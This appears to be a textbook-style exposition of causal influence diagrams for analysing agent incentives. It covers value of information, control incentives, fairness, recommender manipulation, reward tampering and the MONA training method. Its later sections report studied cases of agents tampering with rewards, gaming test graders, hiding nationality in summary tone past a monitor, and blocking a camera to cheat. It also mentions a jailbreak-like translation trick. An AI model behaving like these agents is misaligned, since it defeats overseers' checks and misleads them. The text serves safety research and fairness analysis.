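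The test is sound because, once we know the decision and the other observations, a nonrequisite $X$ gives no further information about the utility. The expected utility of each choice is therefore the same for every value of $X$, so a choice that is best for one value is best for all of them. This lets us change any optimal policy so that the agent always acts as if $X$ had one particular value. The new policy has the same expected utility and doesn't need the link from $X$ to the decision.

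This argument removes only one nonrequisite observation at a time. That could be a problem when there are several, as in the example of the two friends, where the agent could drop either report but not both. Everitt and colleagues solve it with a property of d-separation. If two sets of variables are each d-separated from the utility given the other set, they are jointly d-separated from it. Probabilistic independence lacks this property in general, so each report can be redundant given the other even though the agent needs one of them. The graph test classes both reports as requisite, because an open path leads from each through the coin to the utility.

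### A model in which the observation pays

The test is also complete, meaning that if $X$ is requisite, it has positive value in at least one model with that graph. This is harder to prove, because an open path guarantees only that the utility can depend on $X$. For $X$ to have value, observing it must also change the best choice, as in the hospital example. Everitt and colleagues point out that an attempted proof from 1999 missed this step, and they give a correct proof by constructing a suitable model.

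A game with two coins shows how the construction works. The agent sees the first coin and must guess the second, and a truthful witness reports whether the two match. Neither the first coin nor the report alone helps it guess. Together they reveal the second coin, so seeing the first raises expected utility by 0.5 for an agent that hears the report. This happens because the report is a collider between the coins, and observing it opens the path between them.

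In general, an open path from an observation $W$ to the utility may contain several colliders. The agent must observe each collider or one of its descendants, or the path would be closed. Let $O_1, \dots, O_m$ be these observations. The model is then as follows:

1. At each of the $m+1$ places on the path where arrows lead away in both directions, put a fair coin $S_0, \dots, S_m$ with values 1 and −1.
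2. Let $W$ equal $S_0$, and let each $O_i$ equal the product $S_{i-1}S_i$, which reveals only whether two neighbouring coins match.
3. Let the agent choose $D = 1$ or $D = -1$, and let the utility be $S_m D$.
4. Set all variables that play no part in this to zero.

The agent can multiply everything it sees:

$$W \cdot O_1 \cdots O_m = S_0 (S_0 S_1)(S_1 S_2) \cdots (S_{m-1} S_m) = S_m$$

In the product, every coin except the last appears twice and cancels, so choosing $D$ equal to the product earns 1 every time. Without $W$, the remaining products carry no information about $S_m$, and every policy earns 0 on average. Therefore, no test based on the graph alone can rule out more observations than this one.

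### What a decision responds to

A regulator may care less about what an agent would like to know than about what would change its decision. That can include variables the agent never observes. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to $X$ if, for some intervention do($X=x$) and some state $\varepsilon$ of the noise,

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

The policy stays fixed while $X$ changes. $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

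In the game with two friends, the agent can follow one friend and ignore the other, so neither report has a response incentive. The coin does have one, because if it had landed on the other side, both reports would have been different and an agent that is always right would have guessed the other side.

We can find possible response incentives from the graph by first deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations, which gives the graph's minimal reduction. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to $D$. "Admits" means that at least one model with that graph has the incentive.

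One half of the theorem follows from the soundness of the earlier test, which implies that some optimal policy uses only the links that remain in the minimal reduction. If the reduction has no directed path from $X$ to the decision, changing $X$ can't change anything this policy uses.

The other half needs a model in which every optimal policy responds. Suppose the agent can see the coin only when the light is on, and the light is always on. Let $X$ be 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off, and let the coin's value be 1 or −1. The agent sees the product of the two. Under an optimal policy, it calls the coin correctly every time. If somebody turns off the light, the agent sees 0 whichever side is up. It can no longer call both sides correctly, so at least one of its calls must change. Every optimal policy therefore responds to the light, although observing $X$ would be worth nothing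 because the light is always on without the intervention.

Some response incentives are welcome, such as one on an operator's request to shut down. Others are a cause for concern.

### Predicting a student's grades

Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades as accurately as possible. The model observes each applicant's high school and gender. In this imaginary population, race influences which high school a student attends, and gender has no effect on schooling or grades. The arrows are:

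- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → prediction
- gender → prediction → accuracy

Gender has no value of information, because the prediction and the high school block every path from gender to accuracy. The minimal reduction therefore omits the link from gender to the prediction, so gender can't have a response incentive either.

Race has no value of information because its only path to the grade runs through the high school, which the model already observes. But the high school is requisite, so its link to the prediction stays in the minimal reduction. The path race → high school → prediction therefore remains, so the graph admits a response incentive on race.

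In a made-up example, two racial groups are equally large, and 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 attend North school. The rest attend South. At North, 70% of students get high grades, compared with 40% at South. A model given an applicant's school predicts high grades for North and low grades for South, and is right 65% of the time. Giving it the applicant's race as well would not improve its accuracy. But some students in group 2 would have gone to North if they had belonged to group 1, and the model would then have predicted high grades for them.

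If the university withholds the high school from the model, the model predicts a high grade for everybody and is right 55% of the time. No directed path leads from race to the prediction, so the response incentive is gone. However, race is now worth knowing. High grades go to 64% of group 1 and 46% of group 2, so a model that knew the race would predict high grades for group 1 and low grades for group 2. It would be right 59% of the time, which gives race a value of information of 0.04.

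| Variable | Value of information, school observed | Response incentive, school observed | Value of information, school withheld | Response incentive, school withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no | admitted | admitted | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
| High school | admitted | admitted | admitted | no |
| Education | admitted | no | admitted | no |
| Grade | admitted | no | admitted | no |

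Withholding the school makes the model less accurate, and the model may still find a substitute for race if the university later adds another input that race influences, such as the applicant's postcode. Checking for value of information can reveal this risk before anyone builds the system.

Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe *PyCID*, a Python library that can run these tests once the user lists the arrows and marks the decision and the utility. For the grade example, the library finds that high school, education and grade admit value of information. After the user deletes the link from high school to prediction, it finds no response incentives. If the user also supplies probabilities, it can compute optimal policies and the size of the value of information. Version 0.8.2 of the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* still tests for incentives only in diagrams with one decision. Value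 of information over several decisions needs a more general criterion.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, consider a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. For a policy $\pi$ and a sensitive attribute $A$, such as race, this means

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid pa^D, a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(D = d \mid pa^D, a)$$

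for every decision $d$, every alternative value $a'$, and every combination of observations and attribute that can occur.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if $A$ has a response incentive, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, and if it has none, at least one optimal policy is counterfactually fair. A policy that never responds to $A$ is fair. In the other direction, a fair optimal policy might randomise, so that its probabilities stay the same when $A$ changes but individual decisions do not. We can replace it with a policy that always picks the first decision, in some fixed order, that the fair policy might have picked. This policy is still optimal, and it never responds to $A$.

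Kusner and colleagues had already shown that a prediction is fair if it uses only variables that aren't descendants of the attribute. In the original grade graph, the prediction can depend on both race and gender, so their result rules out neither kind of unfairness. The theorem shows that unfairness by gender never makes the predictions more accurate, while unfairness by race can be needed for the best accuracy.

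The theorem has the same limits as the definition, which counts every path from the attribute to the decision. The original analysis of graduate admissions at Berkeley treated a direct effect of gender as unfair but an effect through the choice of department as fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, without confounding, counterfactual fairness in this example requires equal overall admission rates for men and women. A university could therefore violate counterfactual fairness even if every department treated men and women alike, because women applied more often to departments that reject most applicants. Kusner and colleagues also discuss variants that exempt certain paths, but Everitt and colleagues leave the incentive criterion for these variants to future work.

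Equal rates don't guarantee counterfactual fairness. Suppose half of each racial group attends North, and a coin toss determines each student's school. Heads might send everyone to North, or it might send group 1 to North and group 2 to South, with tails doing the reverse. No records or experiments could distinguish these two models. Race makes no difference to anyone's prediction in the first model, but in the second, every student's prediction would have changed if their race had been different. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) makes the same point with a continuous example. The graph test doesn't require choosing between the two models, but claiming that race actually has a response incentive does.

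### Fair labels and unfair predictions

A model can also create a disparity that is not in its training data. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) compares the gap between groups in the model's predictions with the gap in the labels, the outcomes the model learns to predict.

In one of their examples, 80% of male applicants have maths degrees and 20% have statistics degrees, while for female applicants the shares are reversed. On a hiring test, 51% of mathematicians and 49% of statisticians pass, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. A model sees each applicant's degree and earns a point for each correct prediction of pass or fail. It does best by predicting that every mathematician passes and every statistician fails, so its predicted pass rates for men and women differ by 0.6. If the model instead predicts a probability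 of passing and is penalised by the squared distance from the outcome, its best predictions are 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and the gap between men and women is again 0.012.

The second scoring rule doesn't always help. Ashurst and colleagues describe a music course on which men and women are equally talented and do equally well in the final test. A model predicts the final result from an initial test. All talented men pass the initial test, but only 90% of talented women do, along with 5% of untalented students of either sex. The predictions that minimise squared error are about 0.9 for students who passed the initial test and 0.1 for those who failed, so the average prediction is 0.04 lower for women than for men.

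This happens because the model cannot distinguish test failures caused by low talent from those caused by the test's bias against women. Gender would help distinguish them, so it has value of information. Ashurst and colleagues prove that, under squared error and similar scoring rules, a graph can admit an incentive to widen the gap only if the sensitive attribute is not an input and admits value of information. If the model observes gender, the gap in the music example disappears, and women who failed the initial test now get a prediction of 0.14.

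Closing the average gap doesn't make the predictions counterfactually fair. With gender as an input, the prediction for women is 0.903 if they passed the initial test and 0.14 if they failed, while for men it is 0.907 if they passed and 0.05 if they failed. Since all four numbers differ, a change of gender would change every student's prediction.

Observing the attribute can work better in other cases. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of a car. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so pricing by colour alone overcharges them. In a linear model, an insurer that also observes race can subtract race's influence on colour, which leaves a price based only on aggressiveness. Race is then a material observation without a response incentive,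 because if race changed, the resulting changes in colour and in the correction would cancel out.

### What "admits" allows us to conclude

If a graph doesn't admit an incentive, no model with that graph has it, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. This conclusion can fail if the graph is wrong, for example because it omits an arrow. It also guarantees only that some optimal policy ignores the variable, so a system may still respond to it. If exactly half of North's students got high grades, a model could base its predictions for them on gender without losing any accuracy. A badly trained model might respond to gender even when this made it less accurate.

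An incentive that a graph admits may still be absent. The hospital graph admits value of information for severity, but observing severity has no value there, and the insurance graph admits a response incentive on race that the linear model lacks. Ashurst and colleagues write that incentives "can only be excluded, not confirmed" from the graph, and that confirming one requires the data distribution.

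They also tested how often this possibility occurs, using 1,000 random six-variable models for each of two scoring rules. All the graphs allowed an incentive to widen the gap between groups. The gap grew by more than 0.01 in 20% of the models with right-or-wrong scoring and in 16% of those with a rule such as squared error. These percentages depend on how the researchers generated the models, so they don't measure how common the problem is in deployed systems.

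The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. In the grade example with the school withheld, the graph admits value of information for both race and high school, but observing race is worth 0.04 and observing the high school is worth 0.10.

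## Which variables does an agent gain by controlling?

In the hospital example, a doctor gains nothing by observing severity, but if she could make every case mild, 90% of her patients would recover instead of 70%.

A variable $X$ has positive value of control if the agent could reach a higher expected utility by choosing how $X$ behaves. The agent replaces the equation for $X$ with a new one, $g^X$, that has the same inputs, and picks the best policy to go with it:

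$$\max_{\pi} E_\pi[\mathcal{U}] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} E_\pi[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utilities, and $\mathcal{U}_{g^X}$ is the same sum when $X$ follows the new equation. For severity, the gain is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

The definition uses a soft intervention because fixing a variable at a constant value doesn't always help the agent. Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the forecast. He would gain if the forecast always matched the weather, but a forecast fixed at "rain" would be useless to him.

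Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits positive value of control for $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to a utility. The minimal reduction is the graph with its nonrequisite information links removed, which are the ones the agent can do without. The directed path may run through the decision, as in forecast → watering → grass. Mr Jones gains nothing by controlling when his newspaper arrives, because the newspaper's path to a utility in the full graph depends on a nonrequisite information link.

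To see why the test is sound, suppose $X$ has no path to a utility in the reduction. Giving $X$ a new equation leaves the graph unchanged, so some optimal policy for the new model uses only the links in the reduction. Under this policy $X$ can't affect the utility, so the policy achieves the same expected utility in the original model, and the agent gains nothing from the new equation.

### What the decision can reach

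A variable can have value of control even if the agent has no way to change it. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even when no move could bring it about. Severity is a similar case, since treatment can't change it. To predict behaviour, we need to know which useful variables the decision can influence.

The instrumental control incentive restricts the question to changes that the decision itself can produce. Take an optimal policy $\pi^*$ and an alternative decision $d$. Let $X$ have the value it would have had under $d$, while every other effect of the decision stays as it is under $\pi^*$. The resulting utility is the nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some possible observation $pa^D$ and some $d$ give

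$$E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid pa^D]$$

A graph admits this incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X_d$ always equals $X$. If no path leads from $X$ to a utility, changing $X$ does not affect the utility. In both cases the two sides are equal, so there is no incentive.

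Conversely, if there is a path from the decision through $X$ to the utility, we can build a model with the incentive. Let the agent choose 0 or 1, let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and let the utility be the last copy. The only optimal choice is 1, and giving $X$ the value it would have had under 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0. This test doesn't need the minimal reduction, because a path that starts at the decision can't return to it.

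The definition uses a not-equal sign, so it also covers influence the agent would rather not have. If the best available drug makes patients drowsy and drowsiness lowers the utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on drowsiness, even though the doctor would prefer to avoid the drowsiness.

### The clicks that come through opinion

The recommender's optimal policy is to show the political post, which stirs half of its users and gets 0.6 clicks per user. To test for an incentive on opinion, we keep the political post but give each user the opinion that the apolitical post would have left. Everyone is then calm, and calm users click on the political post 30% of the time:

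$$E[U_{O_{\text{apolitical}}}] = 0.3 \neq 0.6 = E[U]$$

The incentive is present, and half of the clicks come through the changed opinion. We can split the political post's overall advantage of 0.1 clicks per user in the same way. If opinions are held calm, switching from the apolitical post to the political one loses 0.2 clicks per user. Letting opinions change then adds 0.3.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Opinion then has no path to the utility. In the example, predicted clicks for a calm user are 0.3 on the political post and 0.5 on the apolitical one, so the system shows the apolitical post. The drawback is that actual clicks fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

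This works only if the predictions describe the original user. A model fitted to ordinary click records would predict 0.6 for the political post, because half of the people who saw it were stirred when they decided whether to click. The system would show the political post again, and the diagram would still contain no path from opinion to utility, because the prediction model already includes the influence.

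Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the influence of earlier posts by estimating how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own. This wouldn't help in our example, where a single post both stirs up the user and gets the click. The designers would have to measure users' opinions between those two events and use the click rate of users who stayed calm.

### Side effects and intention

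An agent can also change a variable without having any incentive to control it. Suppose calm users clicked on the political post 55% of the time. A system rewarded for predicted clicks would then show that post, stirring up half of its users as a side effect.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses side effects to explain what it means to intend an outcome. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would start the fire even if the car were going to burn anyway.

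In general, an agent that follows policy $\pi$ intends an outcome if guaranteeing the outcome under some other policy $\hat\pi$ would make $\hat\pi$ at least as good:

$$E_\pi[\mathcal{U}] \le E_{\hat\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{Y_\pi}]$$

The notation $Y_\pi$ means that the variables in $Y$ keep the values they have under $\pi$. The full definition fixes them only in certain states of the noise, and requires both $Y$ and that set of states to be as small as possible, to exclude side effects. $Y$ may contain several outcomes because people can act for several reasons at once. A donor might want to help, look generous and get a tax deduction, and might keep the money if donating would achieve only one of these.

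Ward and colleagues build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), in which an agent intends to bring about an outcome only if it is the best outcome possible under the agent's policy. Their counterexample is a video app whose users sometimes fall asleep while it is running. Sleeping users give the app its highest utility, though it can't make anyone fall asleep. The earlier definition implies that the app intends people to watch when they are asleep but not when it hooks them with addictive videos, and the new definition implies the opposite in both cases.

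Intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical test, a path from the decision through the variable to a utility. They can still differ in a particular model, as they do in our recommender. Suppose we guarantee that half of the users will be stirred whichever post they see. The apolitical post still gets only 0.5 clicks, because stirred users are no more likely to click on it. So the recommender doesn't intend to stir anyone, even though the political post would get fewer clicks than the apolitical one if it stirred no one. If stirred users clicked on any post 90% of the time, the same guarantee would raise the apolitical post to 0.7 clicks, and stirring users would count as intended. For a designer worried about manipulation, the control incentive seems the better warning sign, since it is present in both versions.

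The definition also suggests testing an agent by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues apply this to earlier results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept heading for the end of the level, so it hadn't been going there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

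The test can mislead when applied to language models. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, but it is more likely that the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their definition if the agent is optimal under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain, but these are strong assumptions for a language model.

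### Removing one path from the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the idea behind predicted clicks into a general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their objective gives the agent credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate variables $Z$. For an action $a$, it is

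$$\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

The objective is the utility of $a$ when $Z$ has the values it would have had under a default action $\bar a$. Training on it is equivalent to training in a graph with no path from the action to $Z$, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

The choice of default determines which post scores higher. If the recommender's default is the apolitical post, the political post scores 0.3 and the apolitical post 0.5, as before. If the default is the political post, half of the users count as stirred whatever the agent does, so the political post scores 0.6 and the apolitical post still scores 0.5. The agent has no incentive to control opinion in either case, but with the second default it benefits from an influence on opinion that it treats as fixed.

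Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default values. The designers can simulate a policy they trust, forecast how the delicate variables would develop on their own, or freeze them at their current values. No experiment can measure the path-specific effect exactly over more than one time step, because the action affects ordinary variables that then influence the utility both directly and through the delicate ones. The designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions.

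In one example, a person blocks the short path to an ice cream, which melts before the agent can reach it by the long path. The short path is worth 10 and the long one 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its actions as if the person stayed on the path, so it takes the long path.

Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent take a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then deliberately took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. So an agent with no incentive to control a variable can still respond to it, and whether that is acceptable depends on the variable.

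The second experiment used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more loyal when they clicked, and more interested in whatever topics they saw. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate, but allowed the recommender to try to influence loyalty. Over 100 runs, all three kinds of default slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

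Even random recommendations changed people's preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they kept showing people the same topics. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues consider proving stability an open problem and note that several earlier proposals relied on stability without saying so.

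### Tampering with the reward

The delicate variable can also be the reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) adds a node $\Theta_t$ to the diagram for the reward function running at time $t$, so the reward is $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world. The designers want the agent to earn reward along the path action → state → reward. But if actions can alter the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains it, there is a second path, action → $\Theta$ → reward, and the agent can have an incentive to tamper with the reward function.

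In the running example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent that maximises its future reward sets both values to +1 and collects everything.

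One remedy is to make the agent evaluate its plans by its current reward function. Changing the function then no longer makes a plan look better, but it still changes what the agent does later. An agent that takes this into account has a new reason to interfere, along the path action → later reward function → later action → state → current reward. It avoids the user so it can keep collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its reward function would never change lacks this path, so it doesn't avoid the user. It receives the correction and collects diamonds, but it has no reason to seek the correction out.

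The other remedies make the agent pursue a reward function that it can't influence. In direct learning, this is the function the user intends, and the agent treats what the user says and does as evidence about it. Alternatively, the agent can pursue the reward function it predicts it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there.

| What the agent maximises | What it does on the grid | Remaining incentive on the reward function or user data |
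|---|---|---|
| future reward as received | makes rocks and diamonds both count, collects both | to tamper |
| current reward function, expecting it to change | avoids the user, collects rocks | to preserve the function |
| current reward function, planning as if it were permanent | passes the user, collects diamonds | none |
| intended reward function, learned from the user | visits the user at once, then collects diamonds | to make the user's data more informative |
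| reward function that a safe policy would have led to | collects diamonds | to learn what that function would have been |

These results assume that certain arrows are absent from the diagram, which is easy to overlook. For instance, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can inspect the reward function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

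The learning remedies have further drawbacks. An incentive to get more information is usually welcome, but it might lead the agent to interrogate the user forcefully. Direct learning also requires the designers to specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants, and an agent with a wrong specification may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. An agent that relies on a safe policy may ignore a correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy. Both approaches can take a lot of computation.

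An agent can also falsify the reward function's input without changing the function itself, for example by sticking a picture of a diamond on its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's whole history or on its beliefs about the world. The history shows when the agent attached the picture, and an agent that needs to predict what it will see has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are. But somebody must write a reward function that interprets long histories or internal beliefs correctly, and an agent can exploit any misinterpretation. None of these designs helps if the reward function rewards the wrong thing.

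### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Many ways of cheating take several steps: an early action sets up a later reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for such plans by training each action on its own immediate reward. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action in state $s_i$ to maximise the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA chooses it to maximise

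$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The agent's foresight then comes from the overseer. In the diagram for one action, the later states and rewards have no path to this objective, so there is no instrumental control incentive on them. There is still one on the approval, and the agent may learn to take actions that merely look good to the overseer.

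In the first of three test environments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Gemini was already too good at such problems to improve with training, so Farquhar and colleagues had to prompt it to act as a bad programmer. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that repeated one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

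In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The correct answers in this artificial data matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher because it learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the correct answer for English applicants was always rejection.

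When the researchers swapped the nationality and left the rest of the application alone, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply and the MONA model's didn't. A second model penalised any summary that hinted at nationality, and it rarely found anything to penalise in either case. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone, so the hidden code wasn't a response to the penalty.

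The third environment was a small grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score with both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent, which looked one step ahead, didn't. In a further experiment, an agent that started out always blocking the camera stopped doing so under MONA training, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

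The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each loan summary by the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it. The hidden code reappeared, because the summary again had a path to its own reward through a decision. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected test outputs. An agent trained with MONA may still carry out a longer scheme if its first move happens to earn an immediate reward.

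MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have found AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a blunder to top Go players. In 2025 they considered MONA unnecessary for current systems and proposed it for much more capable ones. They also prove that if the overseer's approval equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

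In practice the overseer is likely to be a trained model, and its errors matter. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) rechecks the released results for the camera grid. The agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA training with perfect approval. In small pilot runs with approval learned from data, the best version also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

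## What changes when an agent makes many decisions?

Carey and colleagues introduced response incentives and instrumental control incentives for diagrams with only one decision. Most agents decide repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which they choose the next one.

### Two ways to draw a repeated decision

In a Markov decision process, an agent sees a state, acts and gets a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. In a partially observed process, the agent sees only a signal $O_t$ of the state. Over three steps, the causal influence diagrams have these arrows:

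| | Markov decision process | Partially observed process |
|---|---|---|
| How the state changes | $S_1 \to S_2 \to S_3$, $A_1 \to S_2$, $A_2 \to S_3$ | the same |
| Rewards, for each $t$ | $S_t \to R_t \leftarrow A_t$ | the same |
| What the agent sees | $S_t \to A_t$ | $S_t \to O_t \to A_t$, plus links from any earlier signals and actions it remembers |

In this reading, every action is a decision, and a policy consists of one decision rule per action. In a made-up example, a machine is either good or worn. Running a good machine earns 10 and wears it out half the time. Running a worn machine earns 4 and leaves it worn. Repairing earns nothing but guarantees a good machine at the next step. Each step has four deterministic rules, so three steps have $4^3 = 64$ policies.

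The other reading has a single decision node $\Pi$, the choice among the 64 policies, so all the one-decision theorems apply. The actions become chance variables, each with an arrow from $\Pi$. For instance, the path $\Pi \to A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ means the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the machine's condition at step 2. But the agent picks its policy before it sees anything, so $\Pi$ has no parents and no variable can have a response incentive, even if the policy is to repair the machine whenever it is worn. The graph also admits value of information for $S_1$, although knowing $S_1$ in advance would not help the agent here, because a policy already specifies what to do in each state.

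If each action has its own node, we can ask what each action responds to, but the proofs for diagrams with one decision no longer apply. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the test for value of information to diagrams with several decisions, but leaves value of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives to future work.

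A common compromise is to study one action and treat the rules for all the others as fixed parts of the environment. All the one-decision results then hold for the chosen action, but only given those fixed rules. Farquhar and colleagues analysed MONA, their short-sighted training method, this way, applying the one-decision test to each action in turn.

### Solving from the last decision back

The machine's best policy is easy to find if we start at the last step. The table gives the expected earnings from each step onwards, assuming the best choices at later steps.

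| Step | Good, run | Good, repair | Worn, run | Worn, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 17 | 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 + 0.5 × 17 + 0.5 × 10 = 23.5 | 17 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 17 |

The agent should repair a worn machine at steps 1 and 2 but run it at step 3. Finding this policy required calculating twelve numbers instead of comparing 64 policies.

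The example also shows that fixing later decisions can overstate the value of an earlier observation. Suppose the machine is equally likely to start good or worn. With the best later rules, seeing its condition before the first action raises expected earnings from 18.75 to 20.25, a gain of 1.5. If we instead fix the later rules at "always run", it raises them from 17.25 to 19.75, a gain of 2.5. The gain is larger under the fixed rules because they don't allow the machine to be repaired at step 2.

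Working backwards requires that the best rule for a later decision not depend on the rules the agent followed earlier. To express this in the graph, give each decision $D^i$ an extra parent $\Pi^i$ that stands for its decision rule. Let $Fa(D^i)$ be the decision together with its observations, and $U(D^i)$ the utilities downstream of it. The graph has sufficient recall, or is soluble, if we can order the decisions so that for every $i$

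$$\Pi^{<i} \perp U(D^i) \mid Fa(D^i)$$

where $\Pi^{<i}$ contains the rule nodes of the earlier decisions. We can then optimise the last decision, turn it into a chance variable that follows its best rule, and move on to the one before.

An agent that remembers all its earlier observations and actions has sufficient recall. An agent in a Markov decision process needs no memory, because the current state blocks every path from earlier rules to later rewards. A partially observed process in which the agent sees only the latest signal lacks sufficient recall. Suppose an unreliable gauge reads "worn". The reading must be false if the agent's rule at the previous step was always to repair, but it may well be true if the rule was always to run. The best response therefore depends on the earlier rule.

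### The complete test for value of information

For graphs with sufficient recall, we test whether each observation $X$ of each decision $D$ is nonrequisite, as with a single decision. We delete one nonrequisite information link, test the remaining links again, and repeat until none is nonrequisite. The order of deletion doesn't affect the final graph. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that if $X$ is a chance variable, it has positive value of information for $D$ in at least one model with the original graph if and only if the link $X \to D$ survives. Nilsson and Lauritzen had shown in 2000 that the deleted links have no value, so the new result is that every surviving link from a chance variable can have value.

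Repeating the test matters because one useless observation can make another look useful. Suppose Mr Jones sees in the morning whether the delivery van has passed, and then decides whether to water his lawn. In the evening he sees whether the newspaper came, remembers whether he watered, and decides whether to water again. At first, the van passes the test because of the path van → newspaper → evening watering → grass. But the newspaper is nonrequisite for the evening decision, and once we delete the link from the newspaper to that decision, the van is nonrequisite too.

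The theorem doesn't cover memories of the agent's own past decisions. In the graph with arrows $D \to D' \to U$ and $D \to U$, the test keeps the link from $D$ to $D'$, but remembering $D$ never helps because the agent can choose the best pair of actions in advance.

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the test to a robot that receives suggested actions from a human. They treat the human's policy as part of the environment. The links from the suggestions remain after the test, so the suggestions can be worth observing. This result makes precise an earlier claim that such a robot can learn about its reward from a person's orders.

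### When a later decision makes up for an earlier one

To prove that a surviving link can be valuable, we need a model in which it is. With a single decision, the observation can be a fair coin, and the agent gets utility 1 if its decision matches the coin. This construction can fail when the path from the decision to the utility runs through a later decision. Suppose the agent also sees the coin at the later decision, and the utility depends on whether that decision matches it. The agent can then ignore the coin at the first decision, match it at the second, and still get utility 1 every time.

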